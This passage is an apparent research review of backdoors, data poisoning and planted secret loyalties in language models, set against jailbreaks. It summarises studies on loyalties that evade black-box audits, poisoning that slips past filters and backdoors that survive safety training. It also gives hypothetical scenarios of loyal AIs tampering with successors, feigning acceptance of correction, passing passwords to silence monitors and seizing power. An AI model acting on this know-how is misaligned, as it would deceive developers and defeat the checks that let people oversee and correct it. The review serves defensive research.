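For an AI system that already has such a job, tampering takes almost no extra effort. Some current models also have the technical skill. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5, discovered the weakness behind Zeng and colleagues' attack in February 2026, and Dabholkar and colleagues' agents planted their backdoors from a description of the goal. In both cases, people had assigned the agents the task. Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models probably lacked the intelligence, independence and awareness of their situation to attempt such an attack for their own purposes. The part of that judgement about skill now looks doubtful, at least when the target is a small model whose parameters the agent can edit.

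The threat of prison does not deter an AI system, though the prospect of retraining or replacement might. The developer can record everything the system writes, unlike a human employee's private notes, but people may not have time to read it all. The developer could use copies of the same model to check the work, but they may share its aims.

For an AI system, jailbreaking its successor would be a poor substitute for planting a backdoor in it, because a jailbreak's effect would usually end with the conversation, while a change made in training affects every copy of the successor and perhaps the models it helps to train. Closer substitutes are the options a human engineer has, such as editing code, weakening tests or replacing the finished model. An AI system that writes training examples but can't change the deployment system has only some of these options, so a developer can remove several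 of them by limiting the system's permissions.

### Which security measures have to come first

A developer that wants protection from insiders has to address these paths in a sensible order. Forethought's research note, which ranks planted attacks by how worrying they are, also describes three levels of security, called Plans A, B and C. All three include an audit, in which the developer examines the trained model and tests its behaviour.

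| Plan | Prevents anyone from replacing the deployed model or its prompt | Keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data | Probable easiest path left for an insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | No | No | Replace the audited model with another |
| B | Yes | No | Add poisoned data that nobody has recorded |
| A | Yes | Yes | Write poisoned data that passes both the filters and the audit |

According to the note, the leading AI companies were probably at Plan C in January 2026. An insider at such a company can fine-tune a copy of the model and use it to replace the one that passed the audit, with no need to poison data or hide anything from auditors. A better audit would not help, because the developer would be auditing a model that nobody uses. The note calls this purely an information security problem and would give Plan C only about 5% of new research effort, with 55% for Plan B and 40% for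 Plan A.

To see why the order matters, suppose an insider could succeed 80% of the time by replacing the model and 50% of the time by poisoning the data. Keeping a record of the data would cut the second figure to 10%, but if the costs of the two attacks are similar, the insider would choose to replace the model with or without that record.

A developer that starts with the data record gains nothing against this insider, who can still replace the model and succeed 80% of the time. If the developer prevents replacement first, the insider's success rate falls to 50%. Adding the data record then cuts it to 10%, a larger reduction than preventing replacement achieved. Someone evaluating data security at a company still at Plan C could easily conclude that it isn't worth paying for.

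A company at Plan C should still pay attention to its data. People who post comments on websites and most annotators can't replace its model, and filters and audits immediately reduce the harm they can do, regardless of what a senior engineer could do. A complete record of training data may also take years to build. Forethought expects poisoning to become potentially catastrophic only when AI systems match human experts at AI research, but a company that waits until then to start recording would have no reliable history of the data behind the models it already uses.

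## Hidden loyalties and other harms that a jailbreak cannot reproduce

An insider who can tamper with a model's training may want a model that secretly serves them while appearing to serve everyone else, not just one without refusals. A jailbreak cannot provide that, so the ease of jailbreaking has little bearing on whether to defend against secret loyalties. Estimating the danger is harder, because nobody has yet built the kind of secret loyalty that researchers fear most.

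### A goal instead of a fixed response

An ordinary backdoor pairs a trigger with a response. In Hu and colleagues' attack, for example, the attacker chose in advance both a file path and the command it would trigger. With a secret loyalty, the attacker gives the model the goal of advancing the interests of a person, company or government, called the principal. The model then has to judge in each situation whether it can help the principal, how, and whether anyone would notice.

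In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), Kwon and colleagues count a loyalty as secret only if nobody has disclosed it to the model's operators, auditors or users. If a company openly tells its model to favour the company's products, that loyalty is not secret, and public criticism may be enough to deal with it.

Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of conditions under which the loyalty affects the model's behaviour. Action breadth is how far the model chooses its own actions instead of carrying out ones the attacker specified. A loyalty that only makes the model output a fixed sentence when it reads a password is narrow on both. One that makes the model insert the same security flaw into any American company's code has broader activation but narrow action. A model that starts helping its principal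 only after reading a password, but then does so in whatever way seems best, has narrow activation and broad action.

A jailbreak can replace a backdoor only if the backdoor's activation and actions are both narrow and the attacker is there to type the prompt. A hidden loyalty that activates broadly operates in other people's conversations. If it can take a broad range of actions, the attacker doesn't have to know in advance what to ask for.

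Some serious harms need little or no judgement from the model. Banerjee and Aarne describe two hypothetical cases. In the first, a coding agent in 2028 adds subtle flaws only to American software, at a rate within the normal range for AI-written code. The developer takes nine months to discover this, and by then nobody can separate the safe code from the sabotaged code. In the second, a military drone works normally until it sees a certain marking, then fails to engage the target. A jailbreak could not cause either harm, because the people using the model, the programmer and the drone's operator, are the victims.

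### Three routes to catastrophe, and where a jailbreak would do

Forethought describes a scenario for each of the three planted attacks it ranks. Each scenario assumes AI systems at least as good as human experts at AI research and ends with secretly loyal systems seizing power.

In the story about a loyalty that is always active, a company hands nearly all its research to a loyal model. The model tampers with the development of its successors so that they share its loyalty. Eventually all the company's superintelligent systems serve the same principal.

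An insider could jailbreak an AI that does research and have it corrupt the next model's training data. But the insider would have to instruct it each time, and each instruction could leave a record. A model with a hidden loyalty needs no further instructions, and it can wait for a good opportunity that the insider would never hear about.

A jailbreak may be more useful earlier, when the attacker is planting the loyalty. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) predicts that planting a loyalty will be too difficult for one researcher without a lot of help from AI, so the attacker will direct an automated AI researcher to do it. If that system refuses, the attacker needs a jailbreak or a version without refusals. In that case, the jailbreak is a step in planting the loyalty. Easy jailbreaks make the loyalty easier to plant and so raise the value of defending against the planted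 behaviour, contrary to the sceptical argument.

A hidden loyalty can also stay inactive until the model reads a password. In Forethought's story, an insider puts the password into the company's code or the model's standing instructions. Running copies of the model that read it pass it on to the copies they work with. Once most of the copies have read it, they tamper with later models, and the story continues as before.

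The closest substitute for a backdoor password is a prompt injection that tells each instance to pass the injection on. If each affected instance reaches ten others, the number affected grows only if the injection works more than 10% of the time. The average success rates of about 3% to 4% that OpenAI reported for injections against GPT-5.6 would be too low, while a password that nearly always worked would spread quickly. A password can also look like an ordinary variable name, whereas an injection usually contains instructions that a person or filter might notice. But an insider who can edit the standing instructions without anyone checking could write the loyalty there in plain words.

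The password that only removes refusals is the closest of the three to a jailbreak. It gives the model no goal of its own, and the model obeys whatever instructions follow. In Forethought's story, an insider uses the obedient model to plant a loyalty in a later one, perhaps by hacking into the training system and adding unrecorded data. A jailbreak would be enough for most of this. Forethought's definition of the attack even includes jailbreaks, because if classifiers screen the model, the password must also make it produce universal jailbreaks that fool them.

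Forethought doesn't explain why it finds this attack much less worrying than the other two, but the story suggests a reason. The password gives the insider a model that will help, but they still have to plant the loyalty that does the damage, and they could be discovered while doing so. Forethought also thinks this attack is the easiest to carry out and may be much harder to defend against, presumably because switching off refusals is a simple change that takes little data.

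Forethought still considers the password worse than ordinary access to a model without refusals, because the insider could also use it on the AI systems that monitor their work. If those monitors run on the backdoored model, the insider can put the password in the material they review, along with an instruction to report nothing. At worst, instances of the model pass the password to one another until many are helping with the attack.

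A jailbreak might also fool a monitor, but if it fails, the monitor can report the attempt. Suppose the insider has to get past 20 checks whose results are independent. A jailbreak that works 90% of the time would get past all 20 about 12% of the time, while a password that works 99% of the time would do so about 82% of the time. However, the unlocking backdoors that Hughes and colleagues planted were far too unreliable for this purpose.

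### An experiment with a narrow loyalty

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built what they describe as the first models with narrow secret loyalties. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open-weight model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to be secretly loyal to a politician they call A. If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would benefit A, the model was supposed to encourage the user, even towards violence or sabotage. Otherwise it was supposed to act like an ordinary assistant.

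The training set contained about 60,000 synthetic conversations. In some, the model encouraged an extreme supporter of A. In similar conversations where the user had no extreme intent or the politician was someone else, the model refused. Lamerton and Roger tested the models on new conversations written by a different AI system. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations where it was meant to, at most 2.5% of those without the activating condition, and at most 1% of those about another politician.

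An extremist who wanted this kind of help could look for a jailbreak. But a model with the planted loyalty to A encourages A's supporters even if they never looked for one, and it still refuses people who want to use violence on behalf of A's rivals.

Lamerton and Roger then tried to detect the loyalty through black-box audits, which examine only what goes into a model and what comes out. They gave the auditor five levels of knowledge:

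- Level 1: models can have hidden objectives.
- Level 2: models can have secret loyalties.
- Level 3: the condition that activates this loyalty, but not the principal.
- Level 4: the principal, but not the condition.
- Level 5: both.

At each level they used five techniques: asking the model about its loyalty directly, writing the start of its answer, writing the start of a supposedly private scratchpad, removing the chat format so that the model continued a text, and letting it write both sides of a conversation. Each technique produced 30 answers, or 150 per level. The table shows the share of answers that revealed the loyalty, after Lamerton and Roger checked the positive results by hand. The last three rows are for versions trained on a mixture of poisoned and ordinary conversations.

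| Model | Loyalty appeared when it should | Detected at levels 1 to 3 | Detected at level 4 | Detected at level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.0% | 0% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 7 billion | 69.5% | 0% | 3.3% | 13.3% |
| 32 billion | 70.0% | 0% | 6.0% | 16.7% |
| 7 billion, 12.5% of data poisoned | 61.5% | 0% | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| 7 billion, 6.25% poisoned | 64.5% | 0% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| 7 billion, 3.125% poisoned | 55.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |

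They also used Petri, an AI agent that audits a model through long conversations, and ran 20 audits at each level. The loyalty never appeared at levels 1 to 3, but at level 5 it appeared in 40% to 50% of the audits of the three main models. The smallest Qwen model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its audits before any tampering, so such answers were little evidence of tampering in a model of that size.

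Even the 3.3% rate at level 4 is useful to an auditor, because five of the 150 answers revealed the loyalty and one could be enough to start an investigation. Recognising a real confession is harder than getting one, since models often invent hidden loyalties when asked leading questions. Lamerton and Roger could reject the invented ones because they knew what they had planted. An auditor at level 4 can't make the same check without knowing the activating condition.

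Knowing the condition without the principal did not help at all, which suggests that auditors should start with a list of likely principals. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* puts the number of high-priority principals at about 25, or 500 to 2,000 if the list includes every insider with access to training. Lamerton and Roger warn that testing every principal with every plausible condition would still take too much computation. For example, auditing each pairing of 25 principals and 100 conditions 20 times would take 50,000 audits.

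Lamerton and Roger diluted the poisoned data by adding ordinary conversations, but this did not remove the loyalty. The share of poisoned examples fell, while their number stayed roughly the same, at about 48,000 for each of the three diluted models. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, but it doesn't show that a small number would be enough to instill the loyalty.

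The poisoned data was easier to find than the loyalty. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how concerning 100 random conversations from each diluted mixture were. In the 12.5% mixture, five of the seven conversations with the worst rating were poisoned, compared with three of five in the 6.25% mixture and one of three in the 3.125% mixture. These samples are small, and the poisoned data would be harder to find if an attacker disguised it.

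The loyalty was narrow, appearing in one kind of conversation and leading to one kind of behaviour. *Constitutional AI widens narrow secret loyalty of LLMs* (2026) tried to broaden the smallest model's actions through further training. The original model relied almost entirely on encouragement and how it presented information. The retrained version used five kinds of help, including attacks on an opponent's reputation. Audits still found nothing at levels 1 to 3, and detection at level 4 rose from 10% to 19%. The result comes from one small model with one principal, and another AI model judged nearly all the answers.

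In January 2026, Forethought suggested that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time. Lamerton and Roger's results are evidence against this for narrow loyalties. A broad loyalty would affect more conversations, giving auditors more chances to see it, unless the model could distinguish an audit from real use.

### How hard is a broad loyalty to plant?

Kwon argued that a hidden loyalty should need more poisoned data than a fixed trigger, because the model has to learn who the principal is, what would help them, and how to apply this in new situations. In an online discussion, a commenter replied that a model already knows nearly all of this. For example, a prompt could tell a model that it is secretly loyal to the Chinese Communist Party, and that an unexpected mention of bluebells is a signal from its handler. The model would already know what the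 party wants and how a secret supporter would behave.

According to the commenter, training only has to connect a cue to a kind of behaviour that is already common in the model's training text, such as that of propagandists, advertisers and disloyal employees. The commenter also cited an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on harmless-looking biographical details, such as the name of a dog. The details matched Adolf Hitler, and the model generalised from them to answering as him whenever a request used a certain format.

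Kwon agreed that a model can know how a loyal agent would behave, but argued that it can know this without having a stable disposition to behave that way. Playing a character when a cue appears is also much easier than weighing risks and pursuing someone's interests in situations unlike the training examples. Kwon still expected a loyalty to need more data, but regarded how much more as an open question.

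For comparison, Lamerton and Roger planted a fixed backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model, using an odd sentence about a sunset as the trigger and a declaration of love for A as the response. It worked every time after about 900 training samples, whereas the loyalty needed all 60,000 to reach about 70%. But after about 1,000 samples the backdoor also produced the declaration on 21% of inputs without the trigger, and this fell to 1% only by 16,000. The gap in Kwon's favour is therefore closer to fourfold if the attacker needs the backdoor to stay hidden, and more than sixtyfold if not. The experiment also provides little evidence about loyalties with broad actions, which were the subject of the argument.

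The trained loyalty may also differ from the one the attacker intended. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives the example of an attacker who wants a model to favour Kim Jong Un on a few subjects but gets one that supports authoritarian governments in general, which would be much easier to notice. The post finds little evidence so far that this will be a serious obstacle, and cites Lamerton and Roger's models as having behaved as intended.

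Lamerton and Roger trained another 7-billion-parameter model without the examples of refusal. It showed the planted behaviour where it was not meant to, in 39% of conversations in which the user's extreme views were directed against A and in 19% of those about other politicians, particularly ones who resembled A. The refusals in the full training set corrected this. To plant a loyalty that covers every subject, an attacker would have to anticipate far more mistakes of this kind, or rely on a more capable model to make fewer of them.

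The loyalty must also last. If an attacker plants it in the ninth month of a year's training, the last three months may remove it. To prevent this, the attacker could also train the model to resist correction, for example by pretending to accept the correction. The attacker could instead plant the loyalty at the end, but companies keep training their models after release, which could also remove it. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that poisoned web text is precise enough to plant a sophisticated loyalty. If they are right, most outsiders cannot carry out this attack, which leaves insiders and the governments that recruit them or break into the company.

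### Doubts about the catastrophic stories

Even a lasting loyalty is of limited use to an attacker if the model lacks the judgement to act on it. Banerjee and Aarne thought current models could not yet scheme for an attacker, though this could change in the near future. Their reasons were the same ones that made them doubt current models could tamper with a successor for their own purposes. They added that the same poisoning method might produce a simple bias in today's model and a scheming loyalty in a more capable one. An attacker may therefore not need a new technique, and a developer's only early warning may come from experiments on weaker models.

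The routes to catastrophe are theoretical, and nobody has observed a model passing a planted loyalty to its successor. The nearest case in a deployed model is much milder. Kwon and colleagues report that a leading model consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations* (2026), a post comparing planted loyalties with hidden goals that arise by accident, identifies the model as Grok and the individual as Elon Musk. The post suggests that ordinary training may have produced the behaviour without anyone intending it.

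The same post gives several reasons to think a planted loyalty might fail. The attacker has to give the model exactly the right goal, a version of a problem developers have not solved for their own models. If this fails, the attacker may hand power to a system with some other hidden aim. That risk ought to deter attackers, but the post suggests that many would accept a 90% chance of this outcome for a 10% chance of a loyal superintelligence.

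The model also has to recognise its principal, whose wishes may change. It might rely on a password, private knowledge or the principal's writing style, and an auditor could try to imitate any of these.

A senior executive's main alternative to planting a secret loyalty is probably exclusive control of the company's most capable models, which may be enough if those models never refuse the executive's requests. But the executive would have to keep hiding or defending that arrangement for as long as it lasted.

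## How well backdoor defences work, and whether they also stop jailbreaks

A backdoor defence that doesn't work prevents no harm, even if the attacker has no other way to reach the same goal. A partly effective one can still be worth having. In the earlier example, a backdoor costs the attacker 20, works 80% of the time and leads to a goal worth 100. A defence that catches half of these backdoors cuts the attacker's success rate to 40%. One that catches more than three-quarters makes the attack unprofitable, and an attacker with no alternative would give up.

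Defenders can check the training data, inspect the finished model, retrain it to remove hidden behaviour, or check messages as people use it. They usually don't know the trigger, and often don't know what the backdoor does.

### Checking the training data

Filters easily catch simple data poisoning. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested two filters on a standard backdoor dataset whose trigger was the made-up word "BadMagick". One filter looked for unusually common words, and the other was an AI reviewer given no description of the attack. Each removed every example that contained the trigger.

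The same filters failed against a subtler attack based on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training examples that seem unrelated to it. In one experiment, training on strings of random numbers made a model fond of owls. As in *Insider Training*, Draganov and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love a target, such as Ronald Reagan, and to answer everyday prompts as briefly as possible. They deleted every answer that an AI reviewer or any of about 100 search patterns linked to the target. The surviving examples look harmless. One converts 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit, and another defines an API as "a software intermediary".

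The researchers then fine-tuned other models on these answers and asked them to name their favourite politician, country and so on. Models trained on clean answers almost never named the target. The table shows how often two OpenAI models named it after training on poisoned answers. As a baseline, the researchers removed a tenth of the examples at random. They compared this with two defences. In one, an AI reviewer that knew the target and exactly how the attack worked checked the answers. In the other, another model paraphrased every answer.

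| Target | GPT-4.1: baseline | GPT-4.1: informed reviewer | GPT-4.1: paraphrasing | GPT-4.1 Mini: baseline | GPT-4.1 Mini: informed reviewer | GPT-4.1 Mini: paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% | 36% | 32% | 52% |

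Even the informed reviewer flagged only 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned examples. The word filter flagged about 4% to 5%, hardly more than the 3.6% of clean examples it flagged by mistake. Draganov and colleagues also call the effect of paraphrasing marginal. That seems harsh, since paraphrasing more than halved the planted preference in GPT-4.1 Mini for three of the four targets. But no defence they tried stopped the attack consistently. A classifier trained on samples of the poison stopped the pro-Stalin attack on GPT-4.1 Mini but failed against the other three attacks.

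*Phantom Transfer* has a large practical limit, because in most of the experiments every example was poisoned. The attack's strength depended on the share of poisoned examples, so 2,000 out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. Souly and colleagues found that the strength of their gibberish backdoor depended on the number of poisoned examples instead. A contractor or an AI system that writes a whole fine-tuning dataset could use *Phantom Transfer*, but someone who posts comments on websites could not.

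Draganov and colleagues also planted a version with a trigger, using a dataset that was half clean. Mentioning Reagan made the resulting models more likely to name Catholicism as their favourite religion, and neither the informed reviewer nor paraphrasing prevented this. The reverse pairing, in which Catholicism was supposed to trigger praise of Reagan, worked much less well.

A record of where the data came from could reveal a problem that reading the data doesn't. In this experiment, the teacher's prompt contained an explicit instruction to love the target. A developer who kept that prompt alongside the answers would see the problem at once, provided the attacker couldn't alter the record. This wouldn't work for text from the web, which comes with no such record.

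Better analysis of the data may also help. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, late November 2026) describes a method that identifies the planted preference in the *Phantom Transfer* data without any labelled examples of it. The researchers had both clean and poisoned datasets, which a developer may not have. A list of suspected preferences would still help auditors, because Lamerton and Roger's audits found nothing until the auditor knew whom the model was loyal to.

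### Inspecting the finished model

A defender may have the model but not its training data, because the attacker deleted the poisoned examples or another organisation trained the model. Hughes, Xing and colleagues built their benchmark for this situation. They assume the defender has the model's parameters, knows what the backdoor does (for example, that it switches off refusals), and wants to find the trigger. They argue that a defender who doesn't know the planted behaviour has no hope of finding the trigger, because countless phrases reliably change what any model writes.

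Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) similarly describes testing for known behaviours as relatively straightforward and protecting against unknown manipulation as harder.

The benchmark results suggest that a backdoor's trigger is hard to find even when the behaviour it causes is known. Hughes and colleagues planted several behaviours in six open-weight models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Their simplest search added thousands of tokens, one at a time, to harmful requests and recorded which ones made the model comply. In most models the planted trigger scored highly, but so did many tokens the researchers had not planted. In Qwen3-4B, the trigger ranked near the middle.

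Another test used GCG, a well-known search method that relies on the model's gradients. A gradient measures how much a small change in the input would change the output, so GCG can build a string of text that makes the model increasingly likely to comply. It found many such strings, but never the planted trigger. A version modified to also shift the model's internal refusal signal found stronger jailbreaks but still no triggers.

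The best method used curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes. Hughes and colleagues guessed that a jailbreak only weakens the output of the parameters responsible for refusing, whereas a planted trigger disconnects the refusal from those parameters. They scored each token by how sharply it changed the model's reliance on those parameters. Combining this score with a measure of refusal recovered 42% of the planted triggers.

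If a backdoor works 80% of the time and the attacker has no other method of attack, a 42% chance of discovery would cut the success rate to about 46%. The attack in the earlier example would still be profitable at that rate. The method also examines one token at a time, so it is unlikely to find a trigger such as a topic, which people can express in many ways.

Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers of that kind, such as the year being 2028. They too assumed the defender knows the planted behaviour. Their methods find a change to the model's internal activity that produces the behaviour without the trigger, then compare this change with internal features whose meaning is known. The methods identified the triggers of simple backdoors built for practice but failed in more realistic settings.

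Some methods look for signs of tampering instead of a particular behaviour. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, developed at Microsoft, that relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples. The defender can get the model to reproduce some of these examples and also look for unusual patterns in its attention and output when a trigger is present. An attacker who edits a few neurons directly, as Zeng and colleagues did, gives the model little or nothing to memorise. But such edits stand out in other ways, and Zeng and colleagues' own detector caught most of them.

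If the defender does have the original model from which a suspicious one was fine-tuned, they can examine what changed. *Watch the Weights* (2025) uses this approach to discover behaviours introduced by fine-tuning, without the fine-tuning data. The comparison would not reveal a backdoor already in the original model, such as one from poisoned web text.

These methods make Hughes and colleagues' claim seem slightly too strong, since a defender can sometimes find signs of tampering without knowing its purpose. Clumsy or unusual changes are the easiest to find this way. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a workshop paper on the benchmark, similarly concludes that some techniques can flag a poisoned model but none reliably finds the backdoor. Flagging may be enough for a company choosing between downloaded models, because it can pick another, but a developer that has spent months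 training a model will want stronger evidence before discarding it.

### When a search finds jailbreaks instead

GCG found jailbreaks because it searches for any text that makes the model comply, which can be a jailbreak or a backdoor trigger. Easy jailbreaks can therefore make a backdoor that unlocks the model harder to find, as well as unnecessary for an attacker. Suppose 99 natural strings and one planted trigger all unlock a model, and a search is equally likely to find any of them. The string it finds has a 1% chance of being the trigger. If better safety training eliminates 90 of the natural strings, the chance rises to 10%.

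Real searches are more biased than the one in this example. GCG, for instance, found no triggers at all. But the example gives another reason why progress against jailbreaks could make backdoor defences more valuable: someone looking for a trigger would have fewer false leads.

The search is also useful even if it finds only jailbreaks, because the developer can add them to its safety training or to the tests for its next model. In that case, though, most of the benefit comes from stopping jailbreaks.

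Hughes and colleagues also found that their backdoored models were significantly easier to break with ordinary jailbreaks. An attacker who plants a crude unlocking backdoor therefore makes the model easier to jailbreak, even for people who don't know the trigger. In that case, blocking the backdoor also prevents some jailbreaks, a benefit we would miss if we compared backdoors and jailbreaks only as options for a single attacker.

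Defenders can use the same side effect as a warning sign. A developer that already runs a standard set of jailbreaks could, with little extra work, run it before and after each stage of training and investigate any sudden drop in resistance. The backdoored models also scored between 7.5 points lower and 10 points higher than cleanly fine-tuned ones on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, while their scores on three other tests were nearly the same.

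Neither change proves that someone has planted a backdoor, since benign fine-tuning can also weaken refusals. A careful attacker would try to avoid causing either. Hughes and colleagues expect a defence that fails against their crude backdoors to fail against better ones too.

### What theory says about detecting triggers

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), by Paul Christiano and colleagues, analyses when backdoors can be detected. In its game, an attacker takes a function, which can stand for a model, and changes its output on one input, the trigger, while leaving it the same almost everywhere else. The defender has to recognise the trigger among later inputs. A class of functions is "defendable" if the defender succeeds with high enough probability. Defence is possible because the attacker's strategy has to work for a randomly chosen trigger.

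If the defender has unlimited computing power, the answer essentially depends on the VC dimension of the class, which measures how flexible its functions are. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of yes and no. Roughly, the more flexible the class, the easier it is to hide one odd output.

The paper proves that, with realistic limits on computing, a defender can efficiently protect any class of functions that can be learned efficiently from random examples. Intuitively, the defender can learn a copy of the function from examples that almost certainly don't include the trigger, then look for inputs on which the copy and the original disagree. Some classes can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently. For decision trees of moderate size, which reach an answer through a series of simple tests,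 defence is easier than learning.

If a cryptographic technique called indistinguishability obfuscation works, no efficient backdoor defence exists for circuits of moderate size, meaning networks of logic gates that can carry out any practical computation. The technique scrambles a program so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs the scrambled version came from, which lets an attacker hide a backdoor.

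Since a neural network can be written as such a circuit, no efficient detector could protect every possible model. But this is a worst-case result. The attackers in the experiments described so far trained their backdoors into a model or edited a few neurons, without using cryptography. The encouraging results also assume a random trigger, so they don't cover an attacker who chooses a company's name or a date.

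### Retraining the model

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper from Anthropic, gave an early reason to doubt that defenders can use further training to remove a backdoor they can't find. The researchers trained models to write insecure code when a trigger appeared and to behave normally otherwise. Standard safety training, including fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback and training on difficult prompts, did not reliably remove the behaviour.

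More specialised methods have since done better against that kind of backdoor. In *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (November 2026), Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested several of these methods on a public 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a Sleeper Agents backdoor. They also tested them on Llama-3.1-8B, with a conventional unlocking backdoor and with a new one they had designed to survive such methods. The table shows how often each backdoor still worked.

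| Treatment | Conventional backdoor | Sleeper Agents backdoor | New persistent backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 93.2% | 98.6% |
| Further safety training | 0.0% | 92.0% | 98.1% |
| BEEAR: training against the internal shifts that triggers tend to cause | 0.5% | 0.0% | 97.6% |
| CROW: training for consistency between the model's layers | 7.2% | 59.5% | 96.6% |
| Wanda: deleting the least important parameters | 74.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

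The defender can use any of these treatments without knowing the trigger. Each older backdoor failed against at least one treatment, but no treatment had much effect on the new backdoor. The new backdoor also survived safety training in three larger models. In one of these, which has 70 billion parameters, it still worked on 95.7% of harmful requests after the training. An attacker has to fine-tune the model to plant this backdoor, so these results apply to suppliers and insiders, not to people who publish text on the web.

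Heavier treatment eventually worked. Increasing the extra safety training from three passes over the data to seven reduced the backdoor's success rate to 4.3%. But the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 47.2% to 38.1%. Deleting half the parameters cut the success rate to 0.9% and the test score to 21.8%.

The researchers could manage this trade-off more precisely than a developer could, because they knew the trigger. They could measure the success rate after each treatment and see when the backdoor had gone. A developer without the trigger would have to guess how much treatment to apply, and might damage a model that never had a backdoor. That is a lot to risk for protection against an unlocking backdoor if people can still jailbreak the model.

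Further training can even strengthen a backdoor. In Zhang's experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning taught models to rely on an attacker's tool. Standard guard models did not flag this reliance, and only 4.5% of the cases that AI auditors flagged were real.

### Steering a backdoor off

Steering is a gentler alternative to retraining that adds a fixed adjustment to the model's internal activity while it runs, leaving the parameters unchanged. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues used steering to try to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They wanted to protect people who download altered models from strangers. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning somebody has removed their refusals, and a user can't easily tell whether that person also planted a backdoor.

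The researchers derived one steering adjustment from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect sleeper agents. It worked no better than a random adjustment. No single adjustment switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. An adjustment derived from the trigger worked better, but a real user wouldn't know the trigger. Multiple-choice tests could miss the damage that steering did to a model's written answers.

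Steering can also make jailbreaks easier. *Rogue Scalpel* found that steering a model towards even a harmless concept, such as Portugal, can weaken its refusals.

### Checking messages during use

A detector that runs while people use the model only has to recognise the trigger when someone sends it, not find it in advance. Yi and colleagues' detector, BEAT, does this by checking whether a message stops the model from refusing a separate harmful request. In the main tests, BEAT caught every message containing a trigger, with a threshold that allows false alarms on 5% of other messages. It samples the start of ten answers, which takes about 0.7 seconds on a model with 8 billion parameters.

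Yi and colleagues also tested BEAT on jailbreaks, using Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model. It caught 96% of jailbreaks that put a template of example questions and answers around the request, and 85% of those that added the same universal suffix to every request. It caught only 55% when the attacker tailored the suffix to each request. This pattern makes sense, because a template or suffix that works on many requests will also make the model comply with the harmful request that BEAT uses as its test.

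The attackers in this experiment had prepared their jailbreaks in advance. Yi and colleagues warn that someone who develops a jailbreak against a system that already runs BEAT may get past it, and they leave that case for later research. Anyone with an account can test jailbreaks against such a system, so BEAT would probably catch fewer of them in practice.

People who plant backdoors can also adapt if they know which harmful request BEAT uses, by training the model to keep refusing that request even when the trigger is present. Against this attack, BEAT ranked messages with a trigger above other messages only 43% of the time, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Yi and colleagues consider this attack unrealistic because the defender can keep the request secret and change it regularly.

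In another test, the attacker could make the backdoor harder to detect only by making it less effective. BEAT's ranking accuracy fell from 99.7% to 80%, but the backdoor's success rate also fell, from 60% to 15%. Zhang, Sun and colleagues built a persistent backdoor that avoided this trade-off. It worked on 98.6% of harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the same model Yi and colleagues had used, and BEAT caught none of them at a 5% false-alarm rate. Sampling longer answers didn't improve detection.

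A false-alarm rate of 5% is also high for a popular service. A company handling 100 million messages a day would wrongly flag 5 million of them. It could check flagged messages more closely, but could hardly block them all.

### Which defences serve twice

BEAT works on both backdoors and jailbreaks because it measures an effect they share, the loss of refusals. The only backdoors it covers are therefore unlocking backdoors, the kind a jailbreak can most easily replace. BEAT would probably miss a trigger that makes an agent run a stranger's script or makes a chatbot hostile to a politician, because such triggers leave the model's refusals intact.

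Checks on a model's outputs can cover more kinds of backdoor. A classifier that screens answers works against both triggers and jailbreaks. A program that stops an agent from downloading and running unknown scripts would block the backdoor that Zeng and colleagues planted, the similar one in Hu and colleagues' experiment, and a prompt injection with the same aim. Both checks require the defender to know what harmful output looks like, so a slightly slanted answer or a subtle flaw in code would probably get through.

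| Defence | Does it also reduce jailbreaks? | Does it stop backdoors that a jailbreak can't replace? |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data and recording its origin | Hardly | Yes, if the poison is recognisable or the record reveals it |
| Searching the model for triggers | Yes, if the developer fixes the jailbreaks it finds | Sometimes, if the defender knows the planted behaviour |
| Further safety training | Usually | Unreliably |
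| Checking inputs with a detector such as BEAT | Yes, at least those prepared in advance | No |
| Checking outputs and commands | Yes | Yes, if the harm is visible in the output |

Some backdoor defences also reduce jailbreaks, and that can be part or all of a developer's reason for using them. Data records and data filters have to be justified by the protection they give against backdoors alone, so the case for them depends on there being attackers who have no good substitute for a backdoor.

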